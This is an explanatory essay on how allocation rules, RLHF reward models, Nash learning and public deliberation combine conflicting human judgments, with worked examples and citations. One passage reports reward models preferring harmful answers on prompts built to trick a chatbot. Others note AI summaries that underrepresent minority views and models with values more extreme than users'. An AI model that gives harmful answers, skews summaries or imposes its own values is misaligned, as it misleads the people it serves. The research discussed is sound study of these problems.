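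*Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes an algorithm that simulates a year of kidney allocation in about 15 seconds, down from more than six hours. With that speed, the team could simulate thousands of policies, and committee members could use a website to search for the weights that came closest to their goals.

This approach is better than asking people to pick weights directly, because members can see who gains and who loses before they commit. It also changes what the weights mean, since the committee might give distance a high weight only because doing so helps produce a mix of results it likes, not because it believes distance is important. The committee makes its moral judgment when it chooses the goals, and a survey about the importance of each criterion would not capture that judgment.

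The kidney score is not in use. In July 2025 HRSA halted work on continuous distribution for organs other than lungs until OPTN had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation. According to OPTN (2025), many board members thought the pause was a mistake, and one asked why HRSA had told the board about it instead of consulting it. HRSA replied that the pause would end based on progress, not on a set date. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) confirmed in January that the pause was still in place.

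### Choosing between votes and points

The two methods are similar. Averaging everyone's linear model, as Noothigattu and colleagues do, gives a fixed number of points per year of life and per dependent, which is a weighted score. The remaining difference is that these points come from people's choices between cases, while in OPTN's exercise people answer questions about the criteria themselves. Neither source is fully reliable, because answers to cases can be unstable and many people can't say how much more important one criterion is than another.

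Keeping the individual models separate has a larger effect, first of all on transparency. A lung patient can look up how much each consideration counts toward the score, and OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* directs members to a calculator and a guide to calculating it. The patient may still be unable to check the statistical models behind her survival estimates. With a predicted vote, a food bank could learn that it came fourth, but a full explanation would have to cover every participant's weights. Each participant, however, can inspect her own model and object if it misrepresents her.

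Minorities can do badly under both predicted votes and weighted scores, though averaged weights usually leave them more influence than majority votes on each case. With separate models for each person, designers can at least see how many people disagree, and they can give a group extra votes, as the food project did. A weighted score can protect a small group directly, but only if someone on the committee thinks of that group. The 2023 lung score reserved a fifth of all points for patients under 18, regardless of how most people would choose between a particular child and a particular adult.

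A weighted score is much easier to revise than a predicted vote. OPTN's board needed one meeting to change the lung weights, and a committee can add a new medical test by deciding how many points it is worth. Adding that test to a predicted vote would mean asking every participant to make new comparisons, or guessing how they would have answered. But new participants can join a predicted vote at any time without anyone else having to redo their choices, and an official who wants a different result can't get it by changing a single number. For organs, where medicine changes quickly and patients need to be able to challenge a decision, a published score is probably the better choice, provided that the people it affects can comment before the weights change.

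## How language-model training combines conflicting judgments

A points system works for allocating organs because the relevant considerations fit on a short list. A chatbot has to answer questions about almost anything, so nobody can write such a list for it. Because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, developers instead train language models on these comparisons, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading AI labs use RLHF.

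Annotators, who compare the answers, often disagree. RLHF treats their disagreements as random errors around one shared opinion. Halpern and colleagues point out that if annotators actually hold different values, the same calculation combines their preferences, and its designers have chosen a voting rule without meaning to.

### Compare, score, adjust

RLHF has three steps:

1. Annotators see a question with two possible answers and pick the one they prefer.
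2. A program fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score.
3. Another program adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The second step normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as the kidney surveys did, but with one set of scores for everybody:

P(an annotator prefers y to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Here r(y) is the score of answer y. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The program searches for the scores that make the annotators' choices most likely.

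The third step includes a penalty for moving far from the original model, which keeps the language model from producing odd text that happens to score well. Ideally, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(k × score), where a larger k means that training favors high-scoring answers more strongly. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.2. With k = 1, the better one ends up with a probability of 55%, but with k = 20 it gets 98%. An answer that annotators only slightly prefer can therefore become almost the only one users see.

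A popular variant, direct preference optimization, adjusts the language model without building a separate reward model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that under idealised conditions this gives the same result as using one.

### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how hospitals should allocate livers, and it has three possible answers, one in favor of each of policies A, B and C from the earlier example. The annotators are the same 100 people, who prefer C to A by 60 to 40, C to B by 65 to 35, and B to A by 60 to 40. Assume that the program has unlimited comparisons, covers every pair equally often, and can give each answer any score.

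To find the best scores, the program minimises a total error, which adds up −ln(probability of the recorded choice) over all the comparisons. Raising C's score slightly changes this total in proportion to a simple difference, the share of comparisons that the scores predict C will win minus the share it really wins. At the best fit no small change helps, so the difference must be zero for every answer:

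average predicted win rate = average actual win rate

The right-hand side is the Borda score in another form, since each Borda point is one comparison won. C's 125 points out of a possible 200 give it an average win rate of 62.5%, compared with 47.5% for B and 40% for A. The left-hand side rises with an answer's fitted score, and if we count each answer as tying with itself, it is the same function of that score for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore get a higher fitted score.

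In this case the best scores are about 0.61 for C, 0.2 for B and 0 for A. They get every single comparison slightly wrong, but the averages come out right:

| Comparison | Actual share | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | 60% | 65% |
| C over B | 65% | 60% |
| B over A | 60% | 55% |

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the underlying identity in 1929 while working out how to rate tournament players. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

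Training of this kind favours answers that many people find acceptable compared with many alternatives, so it tends to produce a compromise rather than an answer that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. A developer may want that for a question about liver policy. Critics of the Borda rule object that it also rewards bland answers, since a distinctive answer with strong supporters and strong opponents loses to one that nobody minds.

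### Near-duplicate answers

A Borda score depends on which other options are on the list, as the near copy of policy B showed. The fitted scores have the same weakness, because adding the copy raises B's average win rate from 47.5% to 65%, just above C's 63.3%. Near copies are hard to avoid because language models usually write the answers that annotators compare, and a model may phrase one point in a dozen ways and another in only two.

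Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, tested how near-duplicate answers affect scores, using the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance scored highest at first, but descriptions about art did after the researchers added near-duplicates. The test shows that near-duplicates can change which descriptions score highest, but not how often this happens with real annotators.

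Procaccia and colleagues' fix is to weight each answer by how unusual it is, measured by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Suppose two features place answers on a square, and the data contain answers at three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If someone adds a near copy of the third answer, the two together get 0.42, and the other weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues proved that scores fitted with these weights barely change when near copies are added, and the Paris scores stayed roughly the same.

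The drawback is that a designer has to define "close". A measure based on wording might rate "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" as nearly identical, even though they contradict each other.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from an answer's features, in the simplest case as a weighted sum, rather than setting each one independently. Every standard voting rule ranks one answer above another if all the annotators prefer it, but a reward model that calculates scores this way may not.

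An example adapted from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* shows that a fitted model can contradict an annotator's ranking even when she is the only annotator. She values a unit of clarity twice as much as a unit of detail. Answer K has one more unit of detail than answer L and is equally clear. Answer M has 0.1 units less detail than L and 0.1 units more clarity. She therefore ranks them K, M, L. Suppose the training program must keep the weights on detail and clarity small, so that their squares add up to 1. The best fit gives detail a weight of about 0.998 and clarity only about 0.055, because two of the three comparisons involve K's large lead in detail, and predicting those two correctly with high confidence reduces the error most. The fitted model therefore ranks L above M, although she prefers M.

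Real training may not have such a cap on the weights, but disagreement between annotators has a similar effect. If the scores of two answers are far apart, every annotator who chose the lower-scored one adds a large error, so training keeps the weights small and uses them to fit the comparisons that most affect the total error. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) first established the failure for weighted sums. *Enforcing Axioms* extends the result to more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with limits on their size and weights.

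How much this matters depends on who the "voters" are. Hundreds of annotators will rarely all agree. But some developers judge answers by a few written principles, which often all favor the same answer. If the only two principles are helpfulness and harmlessness, a reward model with this fault could prefer an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful.

The repairs differ in how much of the usual training they keep:

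- *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* replaces the fitting step with a voting rule. The rule fills a ranking from the top, each time choosing the answer with the most head-to-head wins that some set of weights could put there, and never placing an answer above one that everybody prefers to it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the cost at a number of feasibility checks that grows with the square of the number of answers, which is heavy for large data sets.
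- *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a method that is easier to implement and violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than the standard fit. It leaves open how to run it efficiently on many answers.
- The November 2026 version of *Enforcing Axioms* keeps the standard fit and changes the data. It proves that weighted-sum reward models respect unanimity, under suitable assumptions, if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and the two answers always differ by the same amount. In the example, K's lead in detail could then no longer crowd out clarity. Majority preferences can still come out reversed, though, and no real data set is likely to be so even.

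### Comparisons hide how much people care

Suppose 51 people gain 0.1 from answer A and nothing from answer B, while 49 people gain 0.9 from B and nothing from A. If everyone always picks the answer that is better for them, A wins by 51 to 49 and training makes the chatbot give A. The average gain from A is 0.051, compared with 0.441 from B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, using feedback from customers who mostly come from well-off families. These customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grants. Most users benefit slightly, but a minority may never learn how they could afford to go. The researchers also warn that the opposite approach, following whoever has the most extreme preferences, could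 be dangerous.

People's inconsistency makes the problem less severe. Someone who barely cares will sometimes pick the answer that is worse for her, while someone who cares a lot almost never will. Gölz and colleagues assume that a person picks the answer that is better for her with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap in utility)), where utilities run from 0 to 1 and a higher β means more consistent choices. With β = 5, the 51 people pick A only 62% of the time and the 49 pick B 99% of the time, so B wins 68% of all comparisons. A wins only if β is above about 39, when even people with little at stake almost always pick the answer that is better for them.

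Even when choices are noisy, however, comparisons can fail to identify the answer with the highest average utility. Again with β = 5, suppose 20% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest, while the other 80% get 0.1 from every answer except the special one. Every answer wins about half of its comparisons, so the data don't distinguish the special answer from the others, although its average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

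Gölz and colleagues measure such losses by distortion:

distortion = highest achievable average utility ÷ average utility the method delivers

They take the worst case over all populations, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility they could have had. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

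D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is close to β/2 when β is large. For standard RLHF with no penalty for drifting from the original model, they prove that the worst case is no higher than D², and that it grows at least as fast as β.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | D, the best possible guarantee | D², the guarantee for standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
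| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When training limits how far the chatbot can drift from the original model, the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially with β. The proof uses three answers, the best of which appears in nearly all the comparisons. The program fits the scores mostly to how the other two do against the best answer, and can rank those two in the wrong order. This error matters because the original model almost never gives the best answer and the limit on drift keeps the chatbot from giving it much more often, so the chatbot has to choose between the two misranked answers.

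*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the earlier one, defends RLHF as a "decent utilitarian aligner" and focuses on this mismatch between the answers in the training data and the answers the original model gives. If the mismatch is the main problem, developers can improve results considerably by having annotators compare the kind of answers their model produces. The lower bound D would remain, since it applies to every method.

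The same issue affects public rankings of AI models. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers, has fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that the site's top-ranked AI model could therefore be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

### Nash learning from human feedback

One method, Nash learning from human feedback, does reach the best possible guarantee. Without using scores, it looks for a version of the language model that wins at least half the time, on average, against every other version the designer allows. A version wins when a randomly chosen person prefers its answer to the other version's answer to the same question. In practice, training approaches this target by having the model compete against versions of itself.

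This is a search for a maximal lottery, with answers in place of candidates. A chatbot that gives different answers with different probabilities is a lottery over answers, and it is maximal if its expected majority margin is never negative, meaning that no rival beats it on average. In the three-way cycle from earlier, the chatbot gives each answer a third of the time. Standard RLHF would score the three answers equally, so it would leave the original model's probabilities unchanged, even if that model gave A 90% of the time.

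Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of Nash learning is at most D, whether or not drift is limited and regardless of which pairs the annotators compare. This follows because the Nash version wins at least half its comparisons against the version with the highest average utility, which is possible only if the two versions' average utilities are within a factor of D.

This guarantee concerns the worst case, and it doesn't show how strongly people prefer an answer. When the 51 people and the 49 people all choose reliably, Nash learning gives everyone answer A, just as RLHF does. If 51 people rank three answers A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A, Nash learning always gives A, the head-to-head winner, even though the 49 like it least. The Borda rule would pick B as a compromise. Exact copies of an answer don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near copies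 can.

### Learning more about each person

The limit D comes from knowing so little about each person, so the obvious remedy is to ask each person for more. With one comparison per person, a group that is indifferent between two answers gives the same 50–50 result as a group that is strongly and evenly divided. If each person makes the same comparison twice, and people who don't care choose at random, the indifferent people will contradict themselves half the time and people in the divided group hardly ever will.

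Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) generalize this idea in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that a designer can ask about any combination of features. Two comparisons per person are then enough to work out how preferences are distributed across the population, so a designer can use welfare functions that account for inequality. One comparison is enough if people can also say whether their preference is strong.

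Ge and colleagues also prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, which seems to contradict Gölz and colleagues. The results differ because Ge and colleagues scale everyone's weights to the same overall size, so a person who cares little about one question must care more about another. This assumption rules out people who care less about everything the chatbot says. Whether such people should count for less is a moral question that comparison data cannot answer.

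Collecting two comparisons from each person costs little, but developers would have to record which answers came from the same person. According to Ge and colleagues, developers typically don't keep that information.

A reward model can estimate how much people disagree about an answer as well as its average score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a data set from Anthropic in which some annotators had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. A model that estimated a range of scores for each answer, and judged the answer by the bottom of that range, preferred the harmful one 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy at recognising helpful answers was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model. The drawback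 of this caution is that an answer that divides people loses points even when its critics are wrong.

### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 proposal, applies maximin to groups of annotators. It trains a separate reward model for each group, then adjusts the language model to make the lowest group's expected reward as high as possible.

In the example with 51 and 49 people, a chatbot that follows this rule gives answer A 90% of the time. Each person in the larger group gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on average, and each person in the smaller group gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Any other mix would leave one group with less. But always giving B would raise the overall average from 0.09 to 0.441, so the rule gives up most of the possible benefit to protect the larger group, whose members can gain at most 0.1 each.

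The calculation also requires utilities comparable between groups, which annotators' choices don't provide. Adding 1 to all of one group's scores would fit its choices equally well but could change which group counts as worst off. Somebody also has to define the groups. A group of 2% gets as much protection as a group of 50%.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids some of this by letting the chatbot answer different people differently. The method uses what a company knows from a user's account, such as saved settings, and extends the guarantee D to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. Each group's benchmark is the best it could do with one fixed mix of answers, so the method doesn't require comparing utilities between groups. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an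 average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This approach suits coffee recommendations better than liver policy, because a hospital needs one rule for who gets a liver even if a chatbot can tell each user what they want to hear.

### Discouraging false reports

Because RLHF behaves like the Borda rule, annotators can gain by lying. In the earlier example, 51 people rank three answers A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. B wins with 149 Borda points to A's 102. If 48 of the 51 claim to prefer C to B, B drops to 101 points and A wins. Paid annotators may have no reason to do this, but a company that learns from its users' feedback is vulnerable to organised campaigns.

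One remedy, the Median-of-MLEs, relies on a median being harder to shift than an average. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes it as approximately strategyproof, which means that people may gain a little by lying, but not much. Medians can also disadvantage a minority, as Feffer and colleagues' model showed.

### What deployed models use

It is unclear whether any company uses these repairs in a publicly available chatbot. The evidence for them consists of proofs and small tests, such as the coffee ratings and the descriptions of Paris.

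A less noticeable departure from the Borda rule is better documented. Halpern and colleagues report, citing work from 2020 to 2024, that many prominent deployments take a majority vote among annotators on each pair of answers before fitting the scores. This changes the voting rule, though developers may see it as cleaning the data. A 51–49 split counts the same as a unanimous vote, and the scores rank answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. With the 51 people who rank the answers A, B, C and the 49 who rank them B, C, A, the raw comparisons give B the highest score, while the majority votes give it to A.

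## Public deliberation and written principles for AI

A reward model infers a standard from thousands of separate choices, but the people who made those choices never see or approve it. Developers and officials can instead ask people to propose, discuss and approve general principles, then write those principles into a system or a policy. The problems of voting remain, since a group can accept several principles and reject what follows from them, as in the discursive dilemma. But people can read and dispute written principles, and a patient, for example, can complain when a hospital breaks one.

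*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how patients, experts and advocates helped reform US kidney allocation by commenting on proposals over many rounds. Doctors and patient groups praised the resulting formula, which weighs ten variables, but the process took 20 years. The political scientist James Fishkin sees a general trade-off between wide participation, equal influence and careful discussion. A referendum lacks careful discussion, while participation in a citizens' assembly is limited to a small group of randomly selected people who discuss an issue at length. Several software projects try to ease this trade-off.

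### Mapping opinions with Polis

Polis is a website for finding out where a large group agrees. Taiwan's government used it in 2015 to consult people on how to regulate Uber. A consultation works like this:

1. The organisers ask a question and enter a few short statements, such as "Children should come first for livers".
2. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one statement at a time. They can add statements of their own for others to vote on, but they can't reply to anyone.
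3. The program puts the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and draws a map that places people with similar votes close together.
4. It divides the people on the map into a few clusters.
5. It looks for statements that every cluster supports.

In the last step, Polis takes the share of people in each cluster who agree and multiplies these shares together, with a small adjustment when few people have voted. Suppose 100 people form two clusters, one of 80 and one of 20.

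| Statement | Agree in the cluster of 80 | Agree in the cluster of 20 | Agree overall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| Second | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.53 |

The first statement has more supporters, but the second ranks far higher. As with the product of people's utilities, one low number pulls down the whole result. This protects a small cluster much better than a majority vote does, but it nearly gives that cluster a veto, however few people are in it. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how the program draws the clusters. A dozen near copies of one statement don't split its support, because the program scores each separately. But they can change the clusters, because people who disagree on that issue now differ in a dozen columns instead of one.

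Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that Polis and similar tools make limited use of people's reasons. Some kidney patients valued waiting time because they saw it as a sign of urgency, and others because they thought queues were fair. With these tools, both groups would click "agree" on a statement that waiting time should count.

### A constitution from the public

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write principles for a language model. Anthropic already trained its models with constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles, the "constitution", and training then favours the answers it rates higher. About 1,000 American adults submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 38 each. Polis grouped participants into two clusters, which agreed on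 most statements.

The team selected statements with wide support in both clusters, grouped similar ones, and rewrote them by hand as instructions to a model. In an example of such rewriting from *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), "The AI should always avoid sharing personal user data" becomes "Choose the response that does not disclose any personal information".

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The models did about equally well on language, mathematics and helpfulness, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, takes this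 as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. She may be right, but the constitutions also differed in wording and emphasis, so a single comparison can't show that the public's involvement reduced the bias.

Rephrasing a principle can change how a model behaves, even if it keeps the meaning that the public approved. Kyrychenko and colleagues had a language model choose between pairs of answers using 185 different principles, and compared its choices with people's. Positive principles, such as choosing the "most reliable" answer, matched people's preferences better than negative ones, such as choosing the "least unreliable". But models trained on a constitution followed the negative principles better than the positive ones.

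A bigger limitation is that the constitution left out the most divisive statements, including one about giving priority to marginalised communities. A constitution made up of statements both clusters like offers little help when values conflict, which is when guidance matters most.

### The Habermas machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that works with people's reasons as well as their votes. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, call it the Habermas machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works in small groups, typically of five:

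1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings and shows the group the drafts that come out on top.
5. The participants rank those drafts and write criticisms of the winner, and the program uses the criticisms to produce a new set.

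This is a predicted vote, like the food charity's, with pieces of text as the candidates. The program can combine the rankings with the Schulze method, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and resolves cycles by comparing the strength of majorities. Near copies don't split the vote under this method, which is useful when a language model writes all the candidates. An earlier version of the system instead used welfare functions ranging from the average to maximin. These require comparing how strongly different people feel, and people can gain by exaggerating.

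The trials involved 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 groups, an extra member acted as mediator and wrote a rival statement, earning a bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers corrected for length. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and they had no chance to revise their statements after criticism.

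Groups also became less divided. If 80% of a group agree with a position and 20% disagree, its agreement score is 60 points, the difference between the two. This score rose by about 8 points on average but didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, so exposure to other views can't explain the rise. But Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that mediation had this effect whether a human or an AI did it.

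An analysis of the wording found that the first statements weighted minority opinions in proportion to the minority's average share of a group, 29%. That weight rose to 36% after the criticisms. People's own opinions, however, moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%.

Critics mostly object to what the trials measured. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) points out that participants ranked statements but never deliberated with each other, so the machine may have found wording that everyone could tolerate without anyone taking in another person's view. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, stresses that discussion can build relationships, which a good ranking doesn't show. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself didn't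 think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism, saying that a group statement can record a disagreement and that people may endorse it because they find the process fair.

Trust in the process may be misplaced. In a letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may have seen the machine as objective because they didn't understand its design choices, such as the ranking method. A follow-up trial could test this by explaining those choices to half the groups.

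Tessler and colleagues repeated their main results with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity and other respects. Over three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to get rose from 39% to 51%. Participants heard no expert testimony, unlike those in a normal citizens' assembly. No outside team appears to have replicated the trials.

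### What a summary leaves out

The Habermas machine handled five opinions at a time, whereas a government consultation can receive thousands. Officials increasingly use language models to summarise the responses. Suppose 1,000 people comment on the UK's liver score and a model reduces their comments to ten main points. If 15 of them are young patients who object that the score counts only five years of survival, the summary may well omit their point, even though it identifies a flaw that the other 985 people didn't notice. The number of people who make a point is a poor guide to its importance when few are likely to know about the problem.

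*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well AI summaries represent minority opinions. It used 1,000 responses to each of two questions, one on tariffs and one on how AI changes people's lives. People reported whether they considered their own opinion a minority one, and the researchers compared how well each model's summary represented the two groups. According to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), this research found that summaries systematically underrepresent minority views and depend on the order in which the model reads the comments. Newer models may do better. Officials can easily check for the order effect by shuffling the comments and running the summary again.

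Models can also introduce their own values. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with people in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any of the societies surveyed.

In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026), Beth Simone Noveck, who helps train public servants to consult the public, sets standards for such summaries. A summary should be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements, and connect to a real decision. Readers should be able to trace each claim back to the original comments, and the people a summary represents should be able to challenge it. Tracing is probably the most useful in practice, because the young liver patients could then search for their comments and see that the summary had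 left them out.

### Letting participants set the voting rule

Participants can also help decide how to combine their own answers. In Winterthur, Switzerland, a committee of residents drawn by lot distributes about CHF 400,000 a year from a foundation to local cultural projects. In 2024 the committee allocated half by individual votes and half through group discussion. As a result, members never discussed the most popular projects as a group, and some were unsure whether to support what they personally liked or judge on behalf of the city. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes a rule for the 2025 committee that counts both kinds of answer but keeps them separate.

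It builds on the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support. Suppose ten people share a budget of CHF 100,000. Six want three concerts and four want an exhibition. Each concert costs CHF 30,000, as does the exhibition. Funding projects in order of votes would pay for all three concerts and leave too little for the exhibition. Under Equal Shares, each person gets CHF 10,000 to spend. The six can afford two concerts, each paying CHF 5,000 per concert, and the four can afford the exhibition, each paying CHF 7,500.

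The Winterthur version also assigns part of the budget to values. The 38 members agreed on eight "impact fields" and distributed points among them, which produced weights ranging from 19% for curiosity and learning to 6% for tradition and history. They then voted on what share of the budget should go to the fields. Answers ranged from 20% to 80%, with a mean of 49.5% and a median of 50%, so the committee split the CHF 380,000 budget equally between the members and the fields. Each member controlled CHF 5,000, while curiosity and learning had about CHF 36,000 and tradition and history about CHF 11,000.

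Small groups discussed how well the projects served each field and awarded that field's points, and then members voted individually. The program funded a project only if the people and fields backing it could together cover its cost, which was divided among them in proportion to their support. The committee funded 43 of 121 projects. Everyone got a receipt showing which projects their share had paid for, a much clearer explanation than most voting rules allow.

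The members decided how much shared values should count relative to personal taste, a choice that designers usually make. But the foundation fixed the total, and the researchers supplied the type of rule whose settings the members chose. Yang and Scheurer concede that it is debatable whether the result still counts as proportional, because the fields have unequal budgets.

The same idea could apply to a chatbot's constitution if each participant controlled an equal share of a fixed number of principles. A united 30% of participants could then secure about 30% of the principles, including some that the other cluster dislikes and Polis would have ranked low. The drawback is that the principles might contradict each other.

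### Who has the final say at AI companies

None of these methods gives the public power over a company that can ignore the result. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to Landemore, a small team inside the company wrote it after consulting the model and a few outside experts, but not Claude's users. In 2025 Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it, but these users had no vote on any principle.

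In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and funded them to design ways for the public to influence AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach made possible. Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale* and found that the teams shared several unstated assumptions. They suggest that better forms of participation may have to come from outside the industry. In 2025, OpenAI had about 1,000 people around the world judge chatbot answers and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Where the two differed, OpenAI decided whether to change the document, and did so in some cases.

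Meta has run the largest discussions. Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries took part in its 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality, and more than 1,000 joined each of two later forums on generative AI. Here too, the company chose the questions and could do what it liked with the answers. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticizes proposals for public input at OpenAI on the same grounds, since the results would bind the company only if it agreed. A company could partly address this criticism by promising, before it consults anyone, to adopt any principle that passes a stated threshold or publish its reasons for refusing.

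### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Citizens' assemblies are more independent of companies, but so far they have had little power. *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, a report by the EPFL AI Center, describes one that the center held in November 2025 with the University of Geneva and Demoscan. The organisers also surveyed 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. The assembly's 40 participants identified five major issues and made 20 proposals, some to politicians and some to society at large. Researchers had convened the assembly and no parliament had promised to act on it, so the participants could only hope that their proposals would be "well received", according to the report. They also worried that AI may be developing too fast for politics, which is a concern for assemblies too.

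International efforts are at an earlier stage. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) complained that the Paris AI summit included very few public voices. They hoped a global assembly then being set up, initially to discuss climate change, could supply them. Dozens of organisations are campaigning as the Citizens' Track on AI to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September it was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies.

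In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang argued for selecting citizens at random. Landemore now doubts there is time to begin with in-person assemblies around the world, so her August 2026 plan starts with a consultation through the chatbots that already reach a billion people. This could produce a draft constitution for AI within months. People would then test and correct the draft in online discussions, and national assemblies and a global one could later amend or replace it. She accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them.

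### An assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026, Landemore and Tang proposed a more specific job for an assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They note that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just agreed that the most advanced AI should develop at a more careful pace. But neither companies nor governments want to slow down first, because they fear a rival will take the lead.

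Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Hunters who stay together catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the others go hungry. Suppose that slowing down together is worth 4 to each of two companies, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average, which is better than racing only if p is above 75%. Anything that raises its confidence from 60% to 80% would therefore lead it to slow down voluntarily.

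Landemore and Tang argue that this confidence requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Both companies have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. But evaluators the companies bring in, who judge them by the companies' own risk limits, can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose as the witness a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

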